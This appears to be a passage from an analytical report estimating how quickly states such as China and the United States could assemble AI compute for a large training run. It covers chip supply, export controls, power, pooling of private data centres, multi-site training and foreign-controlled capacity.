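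### The case for Chinese catch-up

Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips with fast connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and SemiAnalysis judges it better than Nvidia's system by some measures. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips in late 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed, but Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so the performance of its larger systems will depend on keeping heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI says Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

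Software also affects the result. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a run. More recent claims are more favorable to Huawei. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. In a breakout, Chinese developers would have to train on domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects them to prefer Western chips for some years but to train on domestic ones, at a higher cost, when they have to.

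Better systems and software would let Huawei's chips run closer to their rated speed. That could shorten a breakout considerably, but it would do little to offset a 25-fold gap in production.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area without better lithography, and China can still import most of the machines for bonding the layers. Huawei reports 54 percent higher density and 41 percent lower power for its 2026 phone chip. AI chips are harder to stack because their dies are larger and hotter. In Epoch AI's example, half of two-layer stacks would work with phone-sized dies, but only about 1 percent would work with the largest AI dies. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser logic in 2028.

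China's own EUV machines probably won't arrive until after 2030 either. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on LessWrong, thinks China could then overtake the United States in compute, because American developers would also be short of power. Epoch AI's analysis mostly covers earlier years, so the two views are compatible. In its optimistic case for 2030, China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. An estimate that looks one year ahead can ignore stacked logic and Chinese EUV, but one that runs into the 2030s needs a separate scenario for them.

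### H200 chips from the United States

China could add chips much faster by buying them. In January 2026 the United States began to review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, subject to security conditions. The chips had to pass through the United States first, where a 25 percent tariff applied. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten had the full allowance, they could buy a million H100e, more than Huawei's output for the year.

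Early estimates assumed even larger sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce around 1 million H100e in 2028, which suggests that even 2029 may be too early unless Chinese memory production grows faster than expected.

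Deliveries have been far smaller. In July a US commerce official said that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. If "several" means five, they had about 50,000 chips in total, less than 2 percent of the three million. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. It may approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

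On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending October 25.

At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that $2.4 billion in sales would cover about 80,000 H200s, far fewer than the 600,000 reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in different quarters or under different countries, or the chips may still belong to Nvidia or a distributor. The 600,000 figure also comes from two unnamed people. An analyst might therefore use a range of 80,000 to 600,000 for the Hong Kong stock until better evidence appears.

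Less powerful chips could matter more. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. If each card had a quarter of an H100's computing power (an invented figure), the orders would add more than 750,000 H100e. The orders may not all be filled, and graphics cards are harder to combine in one large training run.

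A breakout estimate should count the chips already in the country and usually assume no future shipments. The H200 trade stopped within a year of opening, even though no breakout had occurred. The rules for other routes are also getting stricter. An American regulation of November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a customer's design isn't a restricted AI chip (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), which should make purchases like the one through Sophgo harder.

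### Electricity and sites

A state can't use new chips until it has the power to run them. The amount each chip needs varies widely, and Huawei's chips need a lot for the work they do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site has an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent before cooling.

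Nvidia's 2026 chips average 3.9 H100e each. Epoch AI gives a general figure of about 1,000 watts per chip, which is usually doubled to cover servers, networks and cooling. A site would therefore need about 0.5 kilowatts per H100e. The newest chips draw more than 1,000 watts, so 0.5 to 1 kilowatt per H100e is a safer working range. A state with Huawei's chips therefore needs at least two to four times as much electricity as one with Nvidia's for the same rated compute.

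The difference is likely to grow, because leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, while Epoch AI's projections for Horinger show no such improvement. A building due there in early 2028 would use Ascend 950 chips and add about 37,000 H100e for 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e.

Even so, chips seem to limit China more than electricity does. At Horinger's current rate, Huawei's whole output for 2026 would need about 1.9 gigawatts for its computing equipment. That is about 11 sites of Horinger's present size, which seems manageable for China's power system. Epoch AI also uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for server racks in the Horinger area, so nearly a quarter of the rack space is empty. Some of that may be ordinary slack or weak demand, but it doesn't suggest a shortage of sites. According to Epoch AI, Horinger has 7 percent of the computing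 capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Hong Kong is an exception. Most of the licensed H200s had to stay there, and the city can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws about 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 840 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Even if Beijing let the chips into the mainland, it would still have to find enough data-center space and power for them.

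The United States faces a much larger power problem because it gets many more chips. If three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to American sites, those chips alone will need about 9 to 17 gigawatts. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts at the end of 2025. Yet memory was still so scarce in 2026 that large customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to have no power for the chips. The evidence suggests that chips still limit the United States as a whole, while power limits particular sites and could become the national limit within a few years.

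Construction times are easier to measure in China, where Epoch AI uses satellite images to date the progress at Horinger. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first AI building was running in June 2025, and the site reached 170 megawatts in August 2026, almost three years after work began. A building there takes about two years from the start of work on its shell to nearly full operation. Another Huawei site, in Wuhu, took an estimated 550 days. Installing the servers takes only about three months.

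In the United States, the wait for a large grid connection is often several years and can be longer than construction, but a developer can sometimes avoid it. Elon Musk's company xAI said that it built its first Memphis site, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days in 2024 by reusing a factory building and bringing in gas turbines. Memphis is a best case and Horinger began as bare land, so comparing them doesn't show that the United States generally builds faster. Because empty factories and spare generators can save time, an analyst should ask about them as well as average waiting times. A government could also take electricity from other users during a breakout, so power is easier to find in an emergency than HBM.

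### Adding new chips to the formula

If a state starts with some chips and adds more at a steady rate, the arithmetic it has completed after a time t is:

**arithmetic = achieved speed per chip × (starting chips × t + chips added per year × t² ÷ 2)**

Here t is in years, and the achieved speed is in operations per year. The second part grows with the square of t because chips are added over time, and those that arrive late have had little time to work. The formula simplifies by assuming that new chips can join the training run as they arrive.

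The central estimate is that China had 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it adds the 500,000 a year that Huawei can make with Chinese memory, a run of 10^28 operations would take 145 days instead of 153, and a run ten times as large would take 3.0 years instead of 4.2. An analyst who is unsure about Huawei's production can therefore estimate how long the smaller run would take fairly well, but not the larger one.

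The steady rate also assumes that there is data center space for every new chip. If data centers take two years to build, any that open in the first two years of the breakout must already be under construction when it begins, and satellite images can often reveal that construction.

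## Pooling privately owned chips into one state effort

The training times so far assume that every chip in a country can work on the same run. In practice, the chips belong to many companies, sit at many sites and are already in use for other work. The United States had roughly 15 million H100e at the end of 2025. Under the basic formula's working assumptions, that stock could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about a day, but no single developer controlled more than a fraction of it.

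To estimate what one state programme could use, an analyst can multiply the national stock by four shares:

**usable chips = national stock × share the state can legally direct × share whose current work it can displace × share with adequate network links × share that can run the same training software**

Each share applies only to the chips left after the previous step. Chips that foreign companies own need a further discount.

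### Legal power

The main American legal tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its most used part lets agencies place priority orders, which suppliers must fill before commercial ones, as Baker Donelson's *The Defense Production Act* explains. The extension described there ran to September 30, 2026, so after that date an analyst has to check whether Congress renewed the law.

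How far the DPA reaches into AI is unsettled. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether the law allows this depends on exactly what the government demands. The version published by Lawfare adds that a law designed for steel mills and tank factories fits awkwardly with a dispute about AI guardrails. Some experts told AP that such a use would be unprecedented and could end up in court. Three days after the threat, President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as *Trump Orders Government to Stop Using Anthropic After Pentagon Standoff* (Barnes, 2026) reports.

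An order for computing time looks more like the traditional uses of the Defense Production Act than an order to change a model's rules does. There is also a recent precedent for using the act to intervene quickly in a company's operations. In March 2026 the Energy Department used it to make an oil company, Sable Offshore, resume pumping in California, although state regulators had kept its pipeline shut (Roosevelt Institute's *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (2026)).

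Schadlow's *Rebooting Defense Production Act* finds that the offices administering the law are often short of staff and expertise. These shortages matter less for chips than for most goods because there are few owners to deal with. According to Epoch AI, five companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

### Displacing current work

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e), Anthropic probably more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Those three companies together had 20 to 30 percent of the chips then running, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15 percent. The estimates are tentative, partly because nobody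 knows how many of the chips sold were already running. Epoch AI puts that number at 16 million H100e if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six.

Companies use the rest of the world's chips to select advertisements and social media posts, serve cloud customers, run smaller developers' models, and generate images and video. A government could interrupt much of this without slowing frontier research. But the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which suggests that few chips were idle, so the government would have to take the capacity from existing users.

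A data centre can change users without any hardware being moved. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A government priority order could similarly change who uses a data centre, but without the owner's consent.

If 72 percent of the chips running at the end of 2025 were American, pooling all of them would have given a state programme five to seven times as much compute as OpenAI had. That is the maximum gain, and it shrinks as the leading developers' share of compute grows. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total and reach 40 percent in two and a half years.

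### An American "Manhattan Project"

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a training run the United States could carry out if its government pooled private compute and spent on the scale of earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP and the Apollo programme at about 0.8 percent, which is $244 billion a year in today's economy. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80 percent going to hardware and performance per dollar improving by 30 percent a year. A 100-day run at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed would total 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second method, which extends the trend in Nvidia's revenue, gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their main estimate is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when they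 wrote and about two years ahead of the trend in training compute.

Pooling alone would account for about one of those two years, because it would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. Commercial investment has since supplied much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, four times the study's budget. Three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output would add about 17 million H100e to the American stock, so that stock has probably passed 27 million H100e, one year before the study's date. A national project launched now would therefore gain mostly from pooling.

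The study's power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, or 0.27 kilowatts each, which the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 could cover. But according to Epoch AI, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has 636 megawatts for computing equipment and 769,000 H100e, or about 0.83 kilowatts each. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that chips running at 40 percent of peak speed draw only 40 percent of their power. At 0.5 to 1 kilowatt each, the project would need 14 to 27 gigawatts. No single site is likely to supply that, so the project would have to train across several.

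They also point out that very large runs need smaller test runs first, which take time no matter how many chips a state has, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply.

### Training across several sites

During training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data and calculates how every parameter in the model should change. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, before starting the next batch. If the groups are at different sites, the traffic between neighbouring sites for each batch is roughly:

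**bits exchanged = number of parameters × bits per parameter**

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers an extreme case in which a model of 72 trillion parameters is trained using 10 gigawatts of power across 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. At 16 bits per parameter, the sites have to exchange about 1.15 × 10^15 bits for every batch, and a batch takes about five seconds. Links of 6 petabits a second would complete the exchange in 0.22 seconds, slowing the run by less than 5 percent. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. For a state in a hurry, the time needed to get permits and lay the fibre would matter more than the cost.

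Some of these links already exist. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network joining its Fairwater sites. Two of these sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are roughly 700 miles apart (GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*). TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre for the network in a year. A government that took over these sites would also get the links, but it would probably find far fewer between the sites of small cloud companies.

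Sites with weaker connections can exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, every site trains its own copy of the model for H steps and then sends only the difference between its starting and current parameters:

**shared update = average over all sites of (starting parameters − parameters after H steps)**

If sites synchronize every H training steps instead of every step, traffic between them falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that H can be as high as 500 with only a small loss in quality. Rounding each number sent from 32 bits to 4 cuts traffic another eightfold, and sites can reduce it further by sending only the largest changes.

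The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. In one set of experiments, splitting a run eight ways reduced performance as much as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating from that pattern gives a factor of about 1.8 for 20 sites. A newer version of the method seems to do better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported no clear loss with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters.

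*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, describes a version of training in which no group of chips waits for the others, so a failure stops only one group. This would matter in a very large pool, because if each chip fails once a year, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations of that case, eight separate groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 27 percent for conventional training and 58 percent for a conventional system that can drop failed chips and carry on. The 58 percent figure is the fairer comparison. The team's physical tests used only about a thousand chips.

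Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a trillion-parameter model exchanging updates as often would need about 170 to 420 gigabits a second.

### The largest documented runs

The best-documented training runs across distant sites are far smaller than frontier runs. The calculations in this table assume six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training data.

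| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,100 times as many |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 760,000 times as many |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained by up to 20 participants at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections for 70 seconds, so they lost only about 5 percent of their time. The model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Since the exchanges took so little time, the model's distance from the frontier comes mainly from the number of chips, around 160.

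Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible but doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips this decade. A state that can order owners to take part doesn't have that problem, but it would still be the first to try training over the internet on hundreds of thousands of chips.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes splitting the model itself among single GPUs, so that no participant has to hold all of it. The system ran at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data centre, but the developers stopped it after two days to save money, long before they had a useful model.

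### Mixed hardware

Douillard, Rush and colleagues also trained a small model on two generations of Google's TPUs at once. When every group of chips had to wait for the slowest, the system lost 16 percent of its time. Letting each group run at its own pace, with a short wait for late updates, recovered the lost time and produced a model of similar quality.

Both generations came from one company and run the same software. A pool of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips would need training code that works on all three, and DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that adapting code to a new chip can take months.

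Chips that can't join the main training run can still help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the scored results. The machines producing the attempts need only a fairly recent copy of the model. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training.

### China's options

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them for one domestic lab to match the Americans. It estimates that China can probably already build clusters of 100,000 GPUs and could later reach 300,000 to 1 million. A million H100 equivalents would be more than half of the central estimate for all of China at the end of 2025. A lack of legal power is unlikely to stop Beijing,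 which in 2023 put science policy under a new Communist Party commission led by a vice premier.

China's best-known pooling scheme is the National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022 with a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025. CSIS compares this with 8,840 exaflops at the leading American labs, about 30 times as much. But it assumes each H100 runs at 4 petaflops, which Nvidia's specifications list only for 8-bit arithmetic in which the chip can skip half the numbers. The ratio falls to about 15 at the ordinary 8-bit speed, and to about 7 if the Chinese target refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

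The network's target equals only 150,000 to 300,000 H100e, so it would cover a small part of China's AI chips even if all its capacity were suitable for AI. CSIS compares the network to an electrical grid. Such a network can send separate jobs to whichever site has room, which is much easier than running one job across all the sites.

Mixed hardware is a bigger problem for China than for the United States. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million accelerators by the end of 2025, about 2.7 million of them Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei. Smuggled chips would add to the mix.

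### From one million chips to a usable number

Suppose a state has one million H100e. All the shares below are invented.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally available | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Current work displaced | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Adequate links | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Compatible software | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| **H100e usable in one run** | **105,000** | **314,000** | **656,000** |
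| **Time for 10^28 operations** | **7.5 years** | **2.5 years** | **1.2 years** |

With all one million chips, the run would take 290 days. If splitting the run between sites also wastes a third of the work, the central case rises to 3.8 years. The low column combines four bad outcomes, so it is probably too pessimistic.

In the central case, the first two steps leave 560,000 H100e under the programme's control. The 246,000 that can't join the main run could still handle experiments and practice data, so an analyst should report both numbers.

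### Speed and visibility

A government could issue the orders within days. Sites already connected by fast links could start training once engineers had adapted the code, which might take weeks or a few months. Gathering the chips in a new building would take longer. Berg and Ho note that even 16 months would normally be very impressive for a project like xAI's first Memphis site.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large single sites are easy to detect. Pooling existing sites, however, changes little that a satellite can see. Rivals would be more likely to notice customers losing service, rental prices jumping or employees talking.

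A state that wanted to keep the effort secret would have to leave most customers alone. If it could displace only 20 percent of current work instead of 70, the central case would fall to about 90,000 H100e, and a run of 10^28 operations would take almost nine years. CSIS suggests that China could hide new clusters at aluminium smelters or near large dams, and that the United States might learn of major advances one or two years late. This delay is only a judgement, but even two years would cover less than a quarter of that run. A run of 10^27 operations would take under eleven months, so a state might finish it before anyone noticed.

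## Discounting rented and foreign-controlled compute

A data centre in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company, run chips that Nvidia designed in the United States, and train models for a Chinese customer. Each of the four countries could count the same chips as its own compute. An analyst therefore has to say whether "a country's compute" means the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, the chips its companies design and support, or the chips its companies use.

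| Measure | What it gives the state in a breakout | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on its territory | It can take over the building | A foreign operator may hold the passwords and employ the staff |
| Chips its companies own | It can order the owners to hand them over | If the chips are abroad, the host government can block this |
| Chips its companies design and support | It can withhold parts, updates and new chips from others | It can't use chips that somebody else holds |
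| Chips its companies use | It can keep working until the provider objects | The provider can end access |

### What the published counts measure

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguish the first three of these measures. They examined nine public cloud companies that together hold about 70 percent of the world market. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the same kind of count, which uses each provider's website and customer menus to list its cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres).

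Hawkins and colleagues found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training AI and nine of which had only hardware for running finished models. The researchers conclude that whether a country has compute sovereignty depends on which level an analyst looks at.

The study shows where AI compute is available to rent, but it counts a region with a few hundred accelerators the same as one with 100,000. It also leaves out chips that companies such as Meta keep for their own use. An analyst can use it to show that a country depends on foreign operators, but would need another source for the chip count in the formula.

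*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) comes closer to measuring quantity. It covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States, and American companies operate 48 percent of them when weighted by investment. The paper calls this an initial estimate, and investment is only a proxy for compute because it also pays for land, buildings and power. Still, when a government builds data centres at home, an American company may run them, and both that government and the US government may claim authority over the same chips.

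Ownership data have a different gap, because they don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so its data show OpenAI and Anthropic owning few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Almost all of it belonged to other companies. Renting is good enough for frontier work as long as the owner agrees to it.

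Several American companies now sell "sovereign" services that promise governments more control over data and equipment. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers. For a breakout estimate, the useful questions are who can log in as administrator and whether the site would keep running if the supplier left.

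### What happens when access ends

A provider that rents compute to a company can close the company's account or block its connection within minutes. The company keeps whatever it has already copied elsewhere. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes at 16 bits each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer that in under half an hour. The data needed to resume training are several times larger and would take a few hours to transfer. A cutoff therefore stops further work but does not necessarily destroy the work already done.

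A government that seizes a foreign-owned data centre gets the hardware. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch, so the company probably couldn't disable them from abroad. The operator could still revoke passwords, wipe the software that manages the cluster, or erase encryption keys before leaving. How much of the site the government could use would depend largely on whether the operator had warning and whether local engineers knew how to run it.

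Chips also fail. Faulty chips and memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days of a Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s, according to Meta's 2024 paper on the models. If each interruption had meant a lost chip, about 9 percent would have failed in a year, and at that rate about 62 percent would remain after five years. A state could also take parts from broken servers to repair others. Over one year, losing the operator's staff and management software would probably hurt more than losing its spare parts. Missing updates would matter less than either, because the installed software would keep working.

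A rough precedent is Russia's decision in 2022 to keep more than 400 leased aircraft after Western sanctions ended the leases. Russian airlines kept flying many of them without normal access to parts and maintenance. AI clusters may be harder to keep running, since one training job needs thousands of chips to work together, but a failure would do less harm because the job can be restarted.

These possibilities complicate the argument in Egan (2025), *Global Compute and National Security*, which recommends that the United States supply more computing to partner countries, partly to gain leverage over how they use it. That leverage is strongest over rented access and future deliveries, and weaker over chips already installed in a country whose government is willing to seize them.

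### The rules on remote access

Until November 2026, American export rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China but generally let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster says the bureau now makes "contestable assertions" about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal.

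The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, closes much of this route. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. An operator needs one if it starts serving such customers with chips it already has. The bureau decides applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

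The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s at one site or across linked sites. Under the working assumptions used so far, 760 H100s would need two years for a training run of GPT-4's size and about 52 years for one of Grok 4's. A company could try to stay under the threshold by renting at many separate sites, but it would need more than 130 sites to reach 100,000 H100e. Those sites might also count as linked under the rule if the company connected them for a single training run.

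Operators that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, so existing rentals did not have to stop in November. The rule could still change. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, and Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, expects a lot to depend on US-China talks before the trade truce ends on January 10.

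Host governments can also help cut off access. On November 24 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in the smuggling investigation, and six related companies. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The response came within about a day, but other governments might react more slowly to a breakout by a large trading partner.

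Congress has considered going further than the November rule, which relies on controls over the export and transfer of hardware. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate remote access itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A separate proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

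The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposes location checks for exported chips. In one method, a chip answers a signed message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Such a check could reveal that somebody had moved a chip, but it wouldn't stop a government from using chips that stayed where they were. Preventing that use would require a shut-off mechanism or a licence that the chip has to renew regularly.

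### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese companies had been training more of their models abroad since that April, when Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies using data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*.

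The amount of compute China rents abroad is uncertain. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that it makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of this rented compute is in Southeast Asia. If China has about 3 million H100e at home at the end of 2026, as the earlier estimates suggest, a 23 percent share implies another 900,000 abroad. This conversion is rough because the institute may have used a different total for China. The 2027 figure also looks doubtful now that large rentals need a licence.

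Chinese customers would have had enough chips to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available. Chinese customers would have needed about a tenth of the available chips, and a smaller share of the larger stock that existed by late 2026.

Estimates from local data are less certain. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of operating data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. These figures cover data centres in general, so an analyst can't convert them directly into a count of AI chips.

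Rented chips may also be less useful than the same number of chips at home. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists as drawbacks small allocations, delays over long-distance connections, queues and limited freedom to customise the systems. A developer that gets several small allocations may be unable to run one large training job.

China's 900,000 rented H100e would matter less than the 3 million it has at home. If every chip could join the same run, 10^28 operations would take 96 days with the domestic chips alone and 74 days with all 3.9 million. Losing the rentals on the first day of an open breakout would therefore delay China by about three weeks. The same loss could delay a smaller state that rents most of its compute by years.

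### Weighting each category

A simple way to discount insecure compute is to divide the chips into categories and estimate what share of each the state could still use over the chosen horizon:

**usable compute = sum of (H100e in each category × share still usable)**

Each chip should appear in only one category, even if it is located in the state, belongs to a foreign company and serves a local customer. The example below uses invented weights and a one-year horizon.

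| Category | H100e | Weight | Usable H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own chips | 100,000 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Foreign-owned chips on its soil | 400,000 | 0.3 | 120,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 200,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| **Total** | **700,000** | | **240,000** |

Without the discount, a run of 10^28 operations would take 1.1 years. With 240,000 H100e it would take 3.3 years.

An analyst can derive the weight for rented chips from the expected date of the cutoff. If access lasts for about five weeks of a one-year horizon, the weight is 0.1, the average share of the chips usable over the year. Over three months, the same five weeks give a weight of 0.4, so an analyst shouldn't reuse a weight from one horizon in an estimate for another. The state's own chips can keep a weight of 1.0 for a year even if a foreign company designed them, but over five years the weight should fall to allow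 for failures.

The weight for foreign-owned chips on the state's soil is harder to justify, because a seizure will usually either work or fail. A weight of 0.3 could mean a 30 percent chance of capturing every chip in working order and a 70 percent chance of getting nothing.

| Outcome of the seizure | Usable H100e | Time for 10^28 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 120,000 | 6.6 years |
| Half the chips work | 320,000 | 2.5 years |
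| All the chips work | 520,000 | 1.5 years |

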